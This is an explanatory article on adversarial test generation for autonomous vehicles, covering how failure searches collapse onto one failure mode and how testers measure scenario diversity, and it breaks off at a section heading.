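# Diversity in adversarial test generation for autonomous systems

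## What does it mean to overfit to test scenarios?

In scenario-based testing of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, engineers describe a traffic situation in numbers, run the system through it in a simulator and record how close the system came to causing harm. The usual reason for working this way, given in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is that testers can specify, repeat and measure such situations. Most situations end uneventfully, so much of the field works on adversarial test generation, which uses algorithms to search for situations in which the system fails. These algorithms can return hundreds of failures that are essentially the same. Researchers who work on diversity in test generation study how to find failures of several kinds, and what goes wrong when testers have only one kind.

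### A car, a cyclist and four numbers

*Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment that illustrates nearly all the concepts needed to understand this subject. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car follows a given route across an intersection. A cyclist starts somewhere nearby and rides in a straight line at constant speed.

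The system under test is the software that drives the car. Testers usually treat it as a black box, which they can run but not inspect. The label also fits a system whose internals are available but too complex to reason about, such as a large neural network (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

A scenario is one fully specified test. Here it is a list x of four numbers: the cyclist's starting position (two coordinates) and velocity (two components). The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters and their ranges allow. That choice limits which failures a search can find, so a search over these four numbers will not find a failure that requires fog or a second cyclist.

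After each run, the tester computes a risk score r(x), which is higher when the car came closer to failing. Ding and colleagues use r(x) = exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance in metres between the car and the cyclist during the run. The score is 1 if their positions coincide, about 0.37 if they come within one metre and below 0.01 if they stay five metres apart. Other scores use the time left before two vehicles would collide at their current speeds. If the score recorded only whether a collision occurred, a search would have nothing to guide it until it found one by chance. For that reason, Wu and colleagues use a stepped score that gives partial credit for near misses.

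Failing scenarios often cluster in failure regions, which are connected parts of the scenario space where the system fails. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) distinguishes regions shaped like compact blocks, long strips and scattered points. In the cyclist experiment, each vehicle route has two separate patches of starting positions from which a collision is likely. Scenarios share a failure mode if they fail in the same way or for the same reason, such as braking too late for a cyclist who comes from the right. Regions and modes need not match one to one. For example, the same late braking could produce two patches on opposite sides of the road.

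Testing the car on randomly drawn scenarios takes too many runs when failures are rare. When Ding and colleagues drew the cyclist's position and velocity uniformly from the whole space, about 9% of runs ended in a collision, but a mature system would fail far less often. If one scenario in a million fails, a tester needs about three million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Trying every combination is also impractical. With 100 values for each of the four parameters, a full grid takes 100 million runs, and each further parameter multiplies that number by 100.

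Recorded traffic does not solve this problem either. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of driving logs, Wu and colleagues found that the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the logs and that 30.39% of opening frames have no other road user within ten metres.

Testers therefore turn to search, which Corso and colleagues describe as turning testing into optimisation. The algorithm uses the scores of past runs to pick scenarios that are likely to score worse. They call finding a failing scenario falsification, and distinguish it from estimating the probability of failure. The gain can be very large. One method that Ding and colleagues compared adjusts a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped probability distribution, until the scenarios drawn from it are dangerous. After roughly 1,000 simulator runs of training, 97% of the scenarios drawn from it ended in a collision.

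The 97% and 9% figures are the shares of tests that fail. They don't measure how many failure modes those tests represent, so the difference doesn't show that one test is ten times better. A single Gaussian has one peak, so its samples gather around one place. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

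### Three problems with one name

In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new data. Writers on scenario testing use the word for at least three problems, which affect the test result, the system under test and the test generator.

Test results can misrepresent a system's performance when the tests are nearly identical. Two hundred scenarios with a cyclist in almost the same place provide little more information than one, however precise the resulting percentage looks. This error can occur even if nobody changes the car.

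Software engineers knew a version of this problem long before self-driving cars. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) treated detecting failures and gaining confidence in a program as separate aims. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguished them more formally, contrasting debug testing, which looks for failures, with operational testing, which draws inputs with the frequencies expected in use. For any failure region, the paper defines the failure rate as the probability that an input drawn in operation lands in the region, and the detection rate as the probability that a debug test does. The 97% of the Gaussian search is a detection rate, which has no necessary relation to the failure rate.

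Developers can also tune the system to the failures that the search found. Suppose engineers see 200 collisions with a cyclist coming from the right and add a rule that slows the car when something approaches from the right at that speed. The car now passes all 200 tests but may be no better at noticing cyclists. Frankl and colleagues note that in ordinary debugging, knowing which part of the input space a failed test came from can make the defect easier to locate but can also lead to a fix that works only in that part. If the driving software is a trained policy, engineers would retrain it on the failures instead of adding a rule. Only experiments can show whether trained systems in fact overfit to narrow sets of failures.

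Finally, the generator can overfit. It may keep producing one failure mode although others exist, which is commonly called mode collapse, or it may exploit the quirks of one system, so that its scenarios cause no failures in others. Wu and colleagues openly accept the second kind of specialisation and fine-tune their generator separately for every combination of driving policies, reasoning that each policy may fail differently.

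By contrast, *ScenePilot* (2026) replays its generated scenarios on controllers other than the one it attacked. It reports that, on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, its scenarios cause higher collision rates than those from earlier generators for most scenario types, and concludes that the failures are not tailored to one policy. It also replays 100 left-turn cases, generated against CARLA's built-in autopilot, on six other driving systems.

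Replays of this sort address only the worry about quirks and don't measure how many failure modes the scenarios cover. A hundred copies of one awkward left turn could make all seven systems fail and still represent one failure mode. Conversely, a generator that works against only one car might cover every failure mode that car has.

Authors easily switch between these meanings. Ding and colleagues (2020) blame single-Gaussian searches for "over-fitting", referring to the generator, and a few lines later warn of a robot that "overfits to one specific risk modality", referring to the system under test. The problems often occur together, since a collapsed generator produces repetitive tests, which encourage narrow repairs. But each can occur alone. A team with a varied test set can still patch its failures one by one, and a team that knows its generator has collapsed can avoid drawing general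 conclusions from the results.

### An example with two failure regions

Suppose the car fails in two regions of the scenario space. Region A, where the cyclist comes from the right, covers 2% of the space, and region B, where the cyclist comes from behind a turning car, covers 1%. (The numbers are invented.) The true failure rate under uniform sampling is 3%. A search returns 200 failing scenarios, all in A.

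The engineers repair the car so that it no longer fails anywhere in A, and they rerun the 200 tests. The measured failure rate drops from 100% to 0%, while the true rate drops from 3% to 1%. The car is safer, but someone relying on the tests could conclude that it has no faults.

The outcome is worse if the repair is narrow. Suppose the 200 tests all lie in one half of A, and the repair works only in that half. B and the untested half of A still fail, and together they fill 2% of the space, but the tests still show a 0% failure rate.

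Engineers might try to guard against overfitting as they would in machine learning, by holding some data back. The search produces 400 failures instead of 200, and the engineers see only half while they work on the car and use the rest as an independent check.

| State of the car | Failures on the 200 tests used for the repair | Failures on 200 held-out tests from the same search | True failure rate under uniform sampling |
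|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| All of A repaired | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Only the searched half of A repaired | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The held-out results match the original ones in every row. Because the held-out scenarios are new, they would expose a repair that had merely memorised 200 exact starting positions. But they come from the same distribution as the tests used for the repair, which excludes B and the other half of A. Random splitting protects against the accidents of a particular sample, but it cannot correct for regions missing from the distribution itself.

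Running a new search on the repaired car is a different and better check. With A gone, the highest remaining risk scores are in B, so the new search may well go there. But it may also get stuck in another region where the car nearly collides but never does, so a search that finds no collisions is only weak evidence that the car is free of them.

Statistical reweighting does not fix the original tests either. Importance sampling, a standard technique surveyed by Corso and colleagues, draws scenarios from a proposal distribution that deliberately favors dangerous ones. It then weights each failure by its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the proposal. If the search draws evenly from A, it picks scenarios there 50 times as often as uniform sampling would, so each failure gets a weight of one fiftieth. Two hundred failures in 200 tests then give an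 estimate of 2%, which is correct for A but omits B. The method is valid only if the proposal gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur, and a tester who has never seen B cannot tell that this condition is violated.

Without a search, 200 uniform draws would find about four failures in A and two in B on average. Frankl and colleagues provide a formula for the expected failure rate after repair, assuming that each observed failure leads to a fix of its whole region. A region with failure rate q and detection rate d contributes q(1 − d)^T to that rate after T tests. For uniform testing, d equals q, so the expected failure rate for A and B together is about 0.17% after 200 tests and perfect repairs, compared with 1% after the search.

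In this example, blind sampling comfortably beats the search, but the result depends on how common failures are. If both regions were a thousand times smaller, 200 uniform draws would have less than a 1% chance of hitting either. They would leave the true failure rate almost unchanged at 0.003%, while a search that finds A would still remove two thirds of it. Frankl and colleagues similarly conclude that for very reliable software, deliberate probing is the only kind of testing that offers much hope of further improvement. The case for diverse search is that random sampling, although it favors no region, is too slow when failures are rare, and a plain search is fast but may only ever reach one failure region.

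The "true rate" here is also simplified, because it is the share of the scenario space that fails, and real traffic is not spread evenly across that space. If cyclists appear behind turning cars more often than the size of B suggests, B could be the greater danger on the road even though it is the smaller region.

### How the 2022 survey states the problem

*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists diversity as one of five open challenges, alongside fidelity, efficiency, transferability and controllability. It argues that dangerous scenarios are rare but varied, and that most generators look for the best scenario that meets the requirements and ignore variety. The survey says that a comprehensive evaluation needs a wide range of scenarios and that similar ones risk overfitting, but it does not specify what would overfit. This warning follows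 a remark about evaluating the car, so the first meaning, a misleading test result, fits best. The closing discussion also mentions overfitting as a difficulty in choosing which generated scenarios to train a driving system on, and there the second meaning is clearly intended.

The survey discusses dependence on one target system under transferability. Its example is a vehicle trained step by step to hit a particular self-driving car. The attack will most likely fail against a different car that takes another route. The survey suggests that the attacker should learn a more general tactic, such as appearing suddenly from behind another vehicle.

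The survey proposes two ways to increase diversity. The first is to search with sampling-based optimisation, such as evolutionary algorithms or Bayesian optimisation, which can return good solutions from several modes. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios and generate new ones from the most dangerous, while Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next. The second is to change the probability distribution from which scenarios are drawn. Developers can regularise it by adding a term to the training objective that penalises concentration, or they can give it several peaks from the start, as in a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of several bell curves.

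These methods are sensible candidates, but using them doesn't guarantee varied scenarios. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm or Bayesian optimiser also searches for one best answer, and a distribution that can have several peaks may still end up with only one. Variety isn't always the aim, either, and the survey recommends a combination of methods that yields a single tight cluster of scenarios for testing the car in one specific situation.

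The survey states the overfitting risk but cites no study and reports no experiment to support it. The arithmetic in the two-region example supports the concern if a search stays in one region. The example cannot show how often real searches do that, or whether a driving system repaired on one kind of failure stays as vulnerable to the others.

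## Why does a search for failures keep finding the same one?

Search algorithms tend to repeat failures because they keep the scenarios that scored well and try variations on them. An early lead for one failure mode therefore tends to grow. The effect is easiest to see in genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, because simple arithmetic is enough to predict how quickly a failure mode disappears from the search.

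### A basic genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random scenarios, called the population, and repeatedly replaces it with a new one. Each round is called a generation. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical genetic algorithm to test Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Each scenario is a list of manoeuvres for the other vehicles on the road, such as a lane change at one moment and a new target speed at the next.

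AV-Fuzzer first simulates each scenario and computes its risk score, called fitness in genetic algorithms. The score depends on a safety margin, which is the distance the car could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to brake comfortably to a stop. A smaller margin means a riskier scenario, so the tool measures the margin four times a second and uses the smallest value.

AV-Fuzzer then uses roulette selection to choose which scenarios continue. It fills each place in the next population with a separate random draw, in which a scenario's chance of being picked is proportional to its score. A high-scoring scenario may be picked several times, and a low-scoring one may not be picked at all.

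Selection only copies scenarios, so it can reduce variety but not add any. The last two steps, crossover and mutation, change the selected scenarios. Crossover swaps a vehicle, with all its manoeuvres, between two scenarios, which can put two dangerous drivers into one scenario. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre with a random one, which can introduce behaviour that no scenario in the population has. Li and colleagues set the probability of crossover at 0.4 and of mutation at 0.3.

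### How a small advantage takes over

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out what selection does on its own, without crossover or mutation. Suppose the population contains scenarios from two failure regions, A and B, and all scenarios from the same region have the same score. Under roulette selection, A's expected share of the next generation is its current share, multiplied by A's score and divided by the average score of the population. The same rule applies to B. Dividing one share by the other cancels the average, which leaves

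p_A(t+1) / p_B(t+1) = (r_A / r_B) × p_A(t) / p_B(t)

where p is a region's share of the population, r its risk score and t the number of the generation. The odds of A against B therefore grow by the ratio of the two scores in every generation.

If A scores 1.2 times as high as B and each starts with half the population, the ratio of A to B after 20 generations is 1.2^20, or about 38 to 1, which gives A about 97% of the population. In a population of 40, that leaves roughly one scenario from B, and there is a 43% chance that the next round of roulette selection drops it, after which selection cannot bring B back.

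A smaller advantage delays this outcome but does not prevent it. With a ratio of 1.05, A needs about 75 generations to reach the same share. Such ratios can come from trivial physical differences. If the search used the score exp(−d) from the cyclist experiment, a ratio of 1.2 would mean that the scenarios in A came 18 centimetres closer to a collision than those in B.

Other selection rules can work much faster. In a binary tournament, the algorithm draws two scenarios at random and keeps the riskier one. A scenario from B survives only if both draws come from B, so in three generations B's share falls from 50% to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%. The size of A's advantage makes no difference. Goldberg and Deb show that one common form of ranking selection, which uses the order of the scores instead of their values, gives the same result on average.

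Equal scores don't protect B either, because selection is random and a group that dies out by chance doesn't come back. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews a proof of this for a simple problem. Candidates are strings of n bits, and the score is the number of zeros or ones, whichever is larger. The two best strings, all zeros and all ones, are equally good. The algorithm copies a random string, flips each bit with probability 1/n and discards the worst string in the population. If the population is small relative to n, the algorithm almost never finds both of the best strings.

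Once the algorithm finds one of the two best strings, copies of it usually fill the population before the algorithm finds the other. From then on, finding the other would require flipping every bit at once. For 30-bit strings, the chance of that is about one in 2 × 10^44 per attempt. Forbidding exact duplicates does not help, because strings that differ by one bit fill the population instead.

When harmless scenarios separate two failure regions, a search that moves in small steps has to pass through low-scoring scenarios to get from one region to the other, and selection tends to remove those scenarios. Searches over bit strings face a similar difficulty, although a mutation that changes a manoeuvre in a driving scenario can have a large effect.

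Losing B from the population matters most for failure modes that the search has approached but not yet reached. A near miss in B may disappear before mutation turns it into a collision. Failures that the search has already found are not lost, because testers record each collision when it happens.

### Where the early lead comes from

The choice of score, which the takeover calculation takes as given, can also favour one kind of failure. Many tools score scenarios by distance. Two cars might approach a junction at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, with one due at the crossing point two seconds after the other. They never come closer than about 14 metres. A distance measure gives a higher score to a car following another at five metres, even if it could brake in time. A search guided by distance will therefore keep the following scenario and drop the crossing one, even though a two-second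 shift in timing would turn the crossing into a crash.

*DriveFuzz* (2022), which describes a rival tool, makes a related criticism of AV-Fuzzer. AV-Fuzzer scores scenarios higher when the tested car gets closer to other vehicles, and it ignores the car's own physical state. The paper concludes from AV-Fuzzer's source code that the tool would inevitably miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found. That figure does not isolate the effect of the score, because AV-Fuzzer also searches a smaller scenario space and counts only collisions between vehicles. It would not report a car that runs a red light on an empty road, for example.

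The width of a region also matters. Suppose that 30% of the scenario space lies on slopes where rising scores lead towards A, and only 3% on slopes that lead towards B. A random starting population will then have, on average, ten times as many scenarios on A's slopes as on B's. Even if B scores 1.2 times as high as A, its group needs about 13 generations to become as large as A's. In a population of 40, there is also a 30% chance that no scenario starts on B's slopes.

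A wide failure region can dominate even without selection. When Li and colleagues ran a purely random generator for 200 hours, it found only one type of violation, compared with five for AV-Fuzzer. This fits the idea that one type was much easier to hit, although the random generator found so few violations (one in the first 20 hours) that little variety could be expected.

Searching near past successes then favors whichever kind of failure the search has already found most often. When AV-Fuzzer finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and fills a new population with copies of that scenario. It mutates them at twice the usual rate for five generations and returns the best result to the main population. This is a sensible way to turn a near miss into a collision, but small changes to a collision often produce another of the same kind, and each one adds to the total number of failures found.

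Li and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a restart. If the score is no better than its average over the previous five generations, the tool generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those least like anything it has tried.

### Three searches on the same road

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AV-Fuzzer with two other methods on Apollo. They used the longest straight road on a simulated map of San Francisco, with two other vehicles that always started from the same positions. They ran each search three times, simulating 1,600 scenarios per run. They counted the collisions that Apollo caused and sorted them into types by the vehicles' trajectories and actions.

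The second method, *MOSAT* (2022), is a genetic algorithm that searches for scenarios that are both diverse and dangerous. It builds them from single manoeuvres and motifs, which are sequences of manoeuvres designed to challenge a driving system. The third is Chen and colleagues' own two-stage search. The table gives averages per run.

| Method | Collisions | Collision types | Steps to first collision | Steps until it had found all its types |
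|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 | 699 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 | 802 |
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 | 1,045 |

AV-Fuzzer and the two-stage search found almost the same number of collisions, but AV-Fuzzer found about 60 per type and the two-stage search about 28. Chen and colleagues examined 100 consecutive steps from each search. In both, collisions occurred in clusters, each descended from a single parent scenario. Each AV-Fuzzer cluster contained only one type of collision, while a cluster from the two-stage search could contain several.

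The two-stage search keeps AV-Fuzzer's restart and much of its basic design. The main change is that it first looks for conflicts, defined here as two vehicles due at the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than collisions. The first stage scores a scenario by the number of conflicts that involve the tested car. It also looks for vehicles that will pass through the same place as the tested car three to 15 seconds before or after it, and changes their speed to bring the arrival times closer together.

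After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which tries to turn those conflicts into collisions by making the other vehicles brake, slow down or speed up at the right moment. Half the time it works on the conflict with the shortest time gap, and otherwise it picks one at random. It scores scenarios by how short their time gaps are, much as earlier tools score them by distance.

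The order of the stages matters when, for example, one scenario has three conflicts, each with a gap of 2.5 seconds, and another has one conflict with a gap of 0.1 seconds. The first stage scores them 3 and 1, but the second stage's formula would score them 1.0 and 5.8. A search that used only the second formula would drop the first scenario early, along with its three possible routes to a collision.

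Such routes can lead to new types of failure. In one run, the two-stage search found three new collision types in quick succession around step 1,200, all from one parent scenario. In that scenario, another vehicle changed lanes and then drove straight on, creating several conflicts with the car. In one of the crashes, the car sideswiped a vehicle straddling the centre line. In another, it ran into a slower vehicle that had changed lanes to pass a stopped one.

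Counting conflicts does not guarantee variety, since a scenario could score well with several conflicts of the same kind. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the first stage's contribution by removing it and giving random scenarios directly to the second stage. This version found 197 collisions of seven types. When they also replaced the targeted changes with random ones, it found 123 collisions of four types.

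Both components clearly helped, but the versions that found fewer types of collision also found fewer collisions, and all three versions found roughly 30 collisions per type. Part of the gain in variety may therefore come from finding more collisions overall. The comparison with AV-Fuzzer is better evidence that the search itself became wider, because both methods found nearly the same number of collisions.

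### How far the results can be trusted

Three runs per method are enough to show that the two-stage search finds more types than AV-Fuzzer, because the worst two-stage run found nine and AV-Fuzzer's best found six. The advantage over MOSAT is much less certain, because MOSAT averaged nine types and found ten in its best run. The claim in the paper's abstract that the two-stage search doubles the diversity found by existing tools is true only of AV-Fuzzer.

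Sorting collisions into types also takes judgement. Chen and colleagues sorted them by eye, which they list as a threat to validity. Someone who divided rear-end collisions more finely could get different totals and perhaps a different gap between the methods, which is one reason to group failures automatically. MOSAT's developers reported 11 types on Apollo, more than Chen and colleagues found with the same tool in any run. Differences in sorting, software version or test length could explain the higher count.

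The experiment used Apollo 7.0 and a 2021 release of the LGSVL simulator, both old by 2026. This is common in the field. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, also tests Apollo 7.0 and uses AV-Fuzzer as a baseline. Current versions of Apollo may not have the same failures. A distance-based search's tendency to repeat itself depends less on the software version, but the methods could still rank differently on a system with fewer or narrower failure regions.

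### Why the number of failures is a poor guide

Even with these reservations, the results show that the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of failure modes. Without its first stage, the two-stage search found a third fewer collisions than AV-Fuzzer but two more types. Chen and colleagues also ran the full method across the whole San Francisco map with three other vehicles. It found 178 collisions per run, compared with 310 on the straight road, but they covered 13 types instead of 11.

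Running a search for longer can widen the gap between the number of violations it finds and the number of distinct types. In the original AV-Fuzzer experiments, the first 20 hours produced 13 violations of five types. Another 180 hours produced 46 more violations but no new types. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was saturated.

But a saturated search may still have missed some failure modes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AV-Fuzzer had found all its collision types by about step 700 on average. At its usual rate, it went on to produce some 170 more collisions, none of a new type. The other two methods found more types on the same road with the same version of Apollo, so AV-Fuzzer had missed some that were there to find.

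## When do two failures count as different, and when does a failure count at all?

Testers need a rule for which failures are of the same kind before they can say that a search missed a failure mode. Chen and colleagues sorted collisions by eye and counted only those that Apollo caused. Both decisions affect the result, because almost any search looks diverse when failures are sorted finely enough, and a search that gets credit for every crash can score well on crashes that no driver could have prevented.

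### Distances between scenarios and between trajectories

The simplest comparison uses the scenario parameters. Testers rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that metres and metres per second carry similar weight, and compute the Euclidean distance

D(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²]

where d is the number of parameters. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use this distance to discard near-copies during a search over 11 parameters. Their threshold is 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5% of the range in each parameter.

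Testers can compute this distance before running a simulation, but it is a poor guide to how the car fails. If a car runs into a braking vehicle, moving both vehicles 50 metres along an empty road produces a scenario that is far from the original by this measure but ends in the same crash. Having a cyclist set off half a second later hardly changes the scenario, but the car may then swerve into oncoming traffic instead of hitting the cyclist.

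Comparing trajectories avoids some of these errors because it uses what happened in the simulation. After the search, Humeniuk and colleagues describe each failure by the vehicles' relative positions and speeds in the last eight time steps before the collision. They record three values per step and apply the same distance formula to the resulting 24 numbers. They set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had labelled by hand as similar or distinct.

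Papers on generating traffic with neural networks often report final displacement diversity. The generator produces several versions of one scene, and the measure is the largest difference between the places where a vehicle ends up, as Peng, Xie and colleagues explain in *LD-Scene* (2025). For one vehicle with final positions e₁ to e_m in m versions, this can be written as

FDD = max ‖e_j − e_k‖ over all pairs of versions j and k.

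The measure depends only on the two most distant versions of a scene, so if a generator produces ten versions, nine of them can be identical without lowering the value. The measure also ignores whether anything went wrong.

### Grids, types and causes

Instead of measuring distances, testers can divide failures into categories and count how many they reach. A grid does this with descriptors, such as the speed of the impact and the side of the car that was hit. Four speed bands and four sides give 16 cells, and

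coverage = cells with at least one failure / all cells.

A test set that reaches six of 16 cells has a coverage of 37.5%. This number depends on where the tester sets the cell boundaries. A crash at 29 km/h and one at 31 km/h may fall into different cells although they are nearly identical. Some cells may also be physically impossible to reach.

Coverage also ignores how evenly the failures are spread, so a set with 195 failures in one cell and one in each of five others scores as well as a balanced one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows an index of evenness from ecology that can make up for this:

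J = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_S ln p_S) / ln S

where S is the number of kinds and p₁ to p_S are their shares. Two kinds with half the failures each give J = 1, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47.

People who sort failures by hand can capture distinctions that no simple descriptor does. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 types of violation by Apollo, ten on a two-lane city road and four more on a four-lane highway. Some are not collisions. In one, the car crosses a yellow line to overtake, and in another it gets stuck because it cannot choose between overtaking and following. AV-Fuzzer found five types in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the same number as in the two earlier evaluations, but each team sorted failures in its own way, so the agreement means little.

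For someone who has to repair the car, the most useful way to divide failures is by root cause, since a proper repair removes every failure with the same cause. Lu and colleagues suggest causes for many of their failure types, and crashes of the same form can have different causes. In one rear-end collision, Apollo's prediction module failed to predict that another vehicle would change lanes. In two other rear-end collisions, its perception software registered two vehicles that had crashed into each other as a single vehicle. The first collision needs a different repair from the other two. One repair may fix both of those, although Lu and colleagues list them as separate types.

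Only a repair that makes the failures disappear would confirm such a diagnosis. Diagnosis also requires access to the software, which black-box testers don't have. If a single neural network does all the driving, there may be no separate module that caused the failures.

### Two measures, two winners

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Suppose two test sets contain three failures each, all starting from the same highway scene with one other vehicle. (The numbers are invented.)

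| | What happens | Where the other vehicle ends up | Final displacement diversity | Failure types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | The other vehicle brakes and the car runs into it, three times | 70, 100 and 130 metres along the road | 60 metres | 1 |
| Set 2 | The car runs into the braking vehicle once, changes lanes into its side once, and once pulls in so close ahead that it is hit from behind | 98, 100 and 103 metres along the road | 5 metres | 3 |

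Set 1 is twelve times as diverse as Set 2 by final displacement diversity, but Set 2 contains three times as many failure modes. Set 2 is better for finding out what is wrong with the car, because variation between failure modes makes it less likely that a fault is missed altogether. Set 1 is still useful because its variation within a failure mode could expose a narrow repair, such as one that works only when the other vehicle brakes late. A single diversity score can't show which kind of variation a test set has.

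### From 200 failures to 12 patterns

Dynasto combines several of these measures and also checks whether each failure is valid. It runs in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, where the tested car shares a two-lane highway with one other vehicle, the adversary. Humeniuk and colleagues used it to test two driving policies trained by trial and error.

Dynasto first trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for behaviour that leads to a crash. At each step the adversary can speed up, slow down, change to the left or right lane, or carry on as before. A genetic algorithm then varies the vehicles' starting positions, speeds, lanes and headings. It replays the adversary's manoeuvres that caused failures earlier, while the tested car can still respond differently.

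Whether a crash counts depends on how much room the adversary left. When both vehicles are in the same lane, Dynasto requires a gap of at least

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2b + v_f τ + d_min

where v_f is the speed of the vehicle behind and v_l that of the one in front. The first term is the difference between their braking distances if both brake at b = 5 m/s². The second is the distance that the vehicle behind covers before it reacts, with a reaction time τ of 0.2 seconds. The last is a reserve of five metres. If both drive at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the vehicle in front is doing only 20, it rises to 32.5 metres.

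Dynasto then checks each collision against rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating when events happen in a recording. A collision is invalid if, at some point before it, the adversary cut in or braked in front of the car at less than the safe distance, or accelerated behind the car in the same lane. The adversary receives a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one, so the rules guide the search as well as filter its results.

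After removing near-copies, Dynasto converts each remaining failure into a sequence of events, with one code per time step. The code 6 means the adversary cuts in ahead of the car, 7 means it slows down in the same lane, 0 means nothing notable happens, and 999 means the vehicles collide. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 describes an adversary that cuts in, brakes and is hit.

Dynasto compares two sequences by their Levenshtein (edit) distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. This removes small differences in position, but timing still matters. If the same cut-in happens two steps earlier, the sequence becomes 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, at a distance of 2 from the original. If the cut-in doesn't happen, the 6 becomes a 0 and the distance is 1. By this measure, a crash without the cut-in is closer to the original than the same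 crash with an earlier one.

Finally, Dynasto links each failure to its k nearest neighbours in a graph. Each link has a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the edit distance, so identical sequences get a weight of 1 and sequences three edits apart get 0.25. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned this step until it reproduced the seven clusters into which they had sorted about 100 scenarios. The method is automatic once tuned, but its groupings still depend on their judgement of which scenarios belong together.

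For each tested policy, about 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns. In the videos, for example, cars changed lanes into a neighbouring vehicle, did not brake for a slowing one, or pulled in too close in front of another. One pattern appeared in only one of the two policies. Humeniuk and colleagues also group the dominant patterns into two broad categories, unsafe sideways movement and inadequate braking or speed control, so the paper's own count of failure types depends on the level of detail.

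### What Dynasto gained

Humeniuk and colleagues allowed each method 4,000 test runs and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Dynasto found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures and about 50% more clusters than the adversary alone. It also found about 20% more clusters than a version that trained the adversary and searched for starting conditions at the same time. The paper gives somewhat different figures in different places, including a gain of up to 70% in clusters.

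Part of the gain in variety may come simply from finding more failures, as with Chen and colleagues' two-stage search. Dynasto's clustering could add to this effect because it links each failure to a fixed number of neighbours in a graph, which can split into more groups as it grows.

Humeniuk and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm with random search over the starting conditions. The genetic version found about 10% more clusters on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. For one of the two policies, it also found 31% more failures. The genetic algorithm was therefore better at producing failures but had no clear advantage in producing new kinds, as expected of a method that builds new tests from its most successful ones. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a small real advantage. The random version was also not entirely random, since it replayed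 manoeuvres that the trained adversary had already found to be dangerous.

### Does a reward for variety produce absurd tests?

Critics of diversity measures can point out that there are many more ways to drive absurdly than sensibly. A search rewarded for variety will therefore increasingly produce scenarios in which other vehicles leave the road, stop for no reason or drive straight at the tested car. These failures are varied, but we may learn nothing from them about how safe the car is.

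Final displacement diversity is especially open to this objection. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generates traffic with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. The main model, which works on a compressed description of the traffic, scored 14.66 metres, while a variant that works directly on the trajectories scored 3,549 metres. The scenes cover six seconds, so two versions of a vehicle could only end up that far apart if at least one of them averaged nearly 300 metres per second. The variant's distribution of speeds was also about 26 times further from that of recorded traffic than the main model's was. Xie and colleagues treat the result as a sign of unrealistic traffic, but someone who ranked the two models by diversity alone would wrongly choose the variant.

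Peng and colleagues' results show a milder version of the same problem. Their generator has three levels of aggressiveness. From the weakest to the strongest, final displacement diversity rises from 59.52 to 78.44 metres, but the share of adversaries that leave the road also rises, from 10.81% to 14.53%. From medium to strong, the rate of collisions with the tested car falls slightly, from 40.75% to 39.33%.

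Searches for failures have a related weakness, because the easiest way to cause a crash is often to ram the car. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study that generated 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles. When they ran four existing methods on Apollo, between 5% and 17% of the violations were Apollo's fault. For AV-Fuzzer, Apollo was at fault in 37 of 260 violations. A diversity score for all 260 would mostly measure how varied the other vehicles' bad driving was.

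### Ways to keep a search honest, and what they leave out

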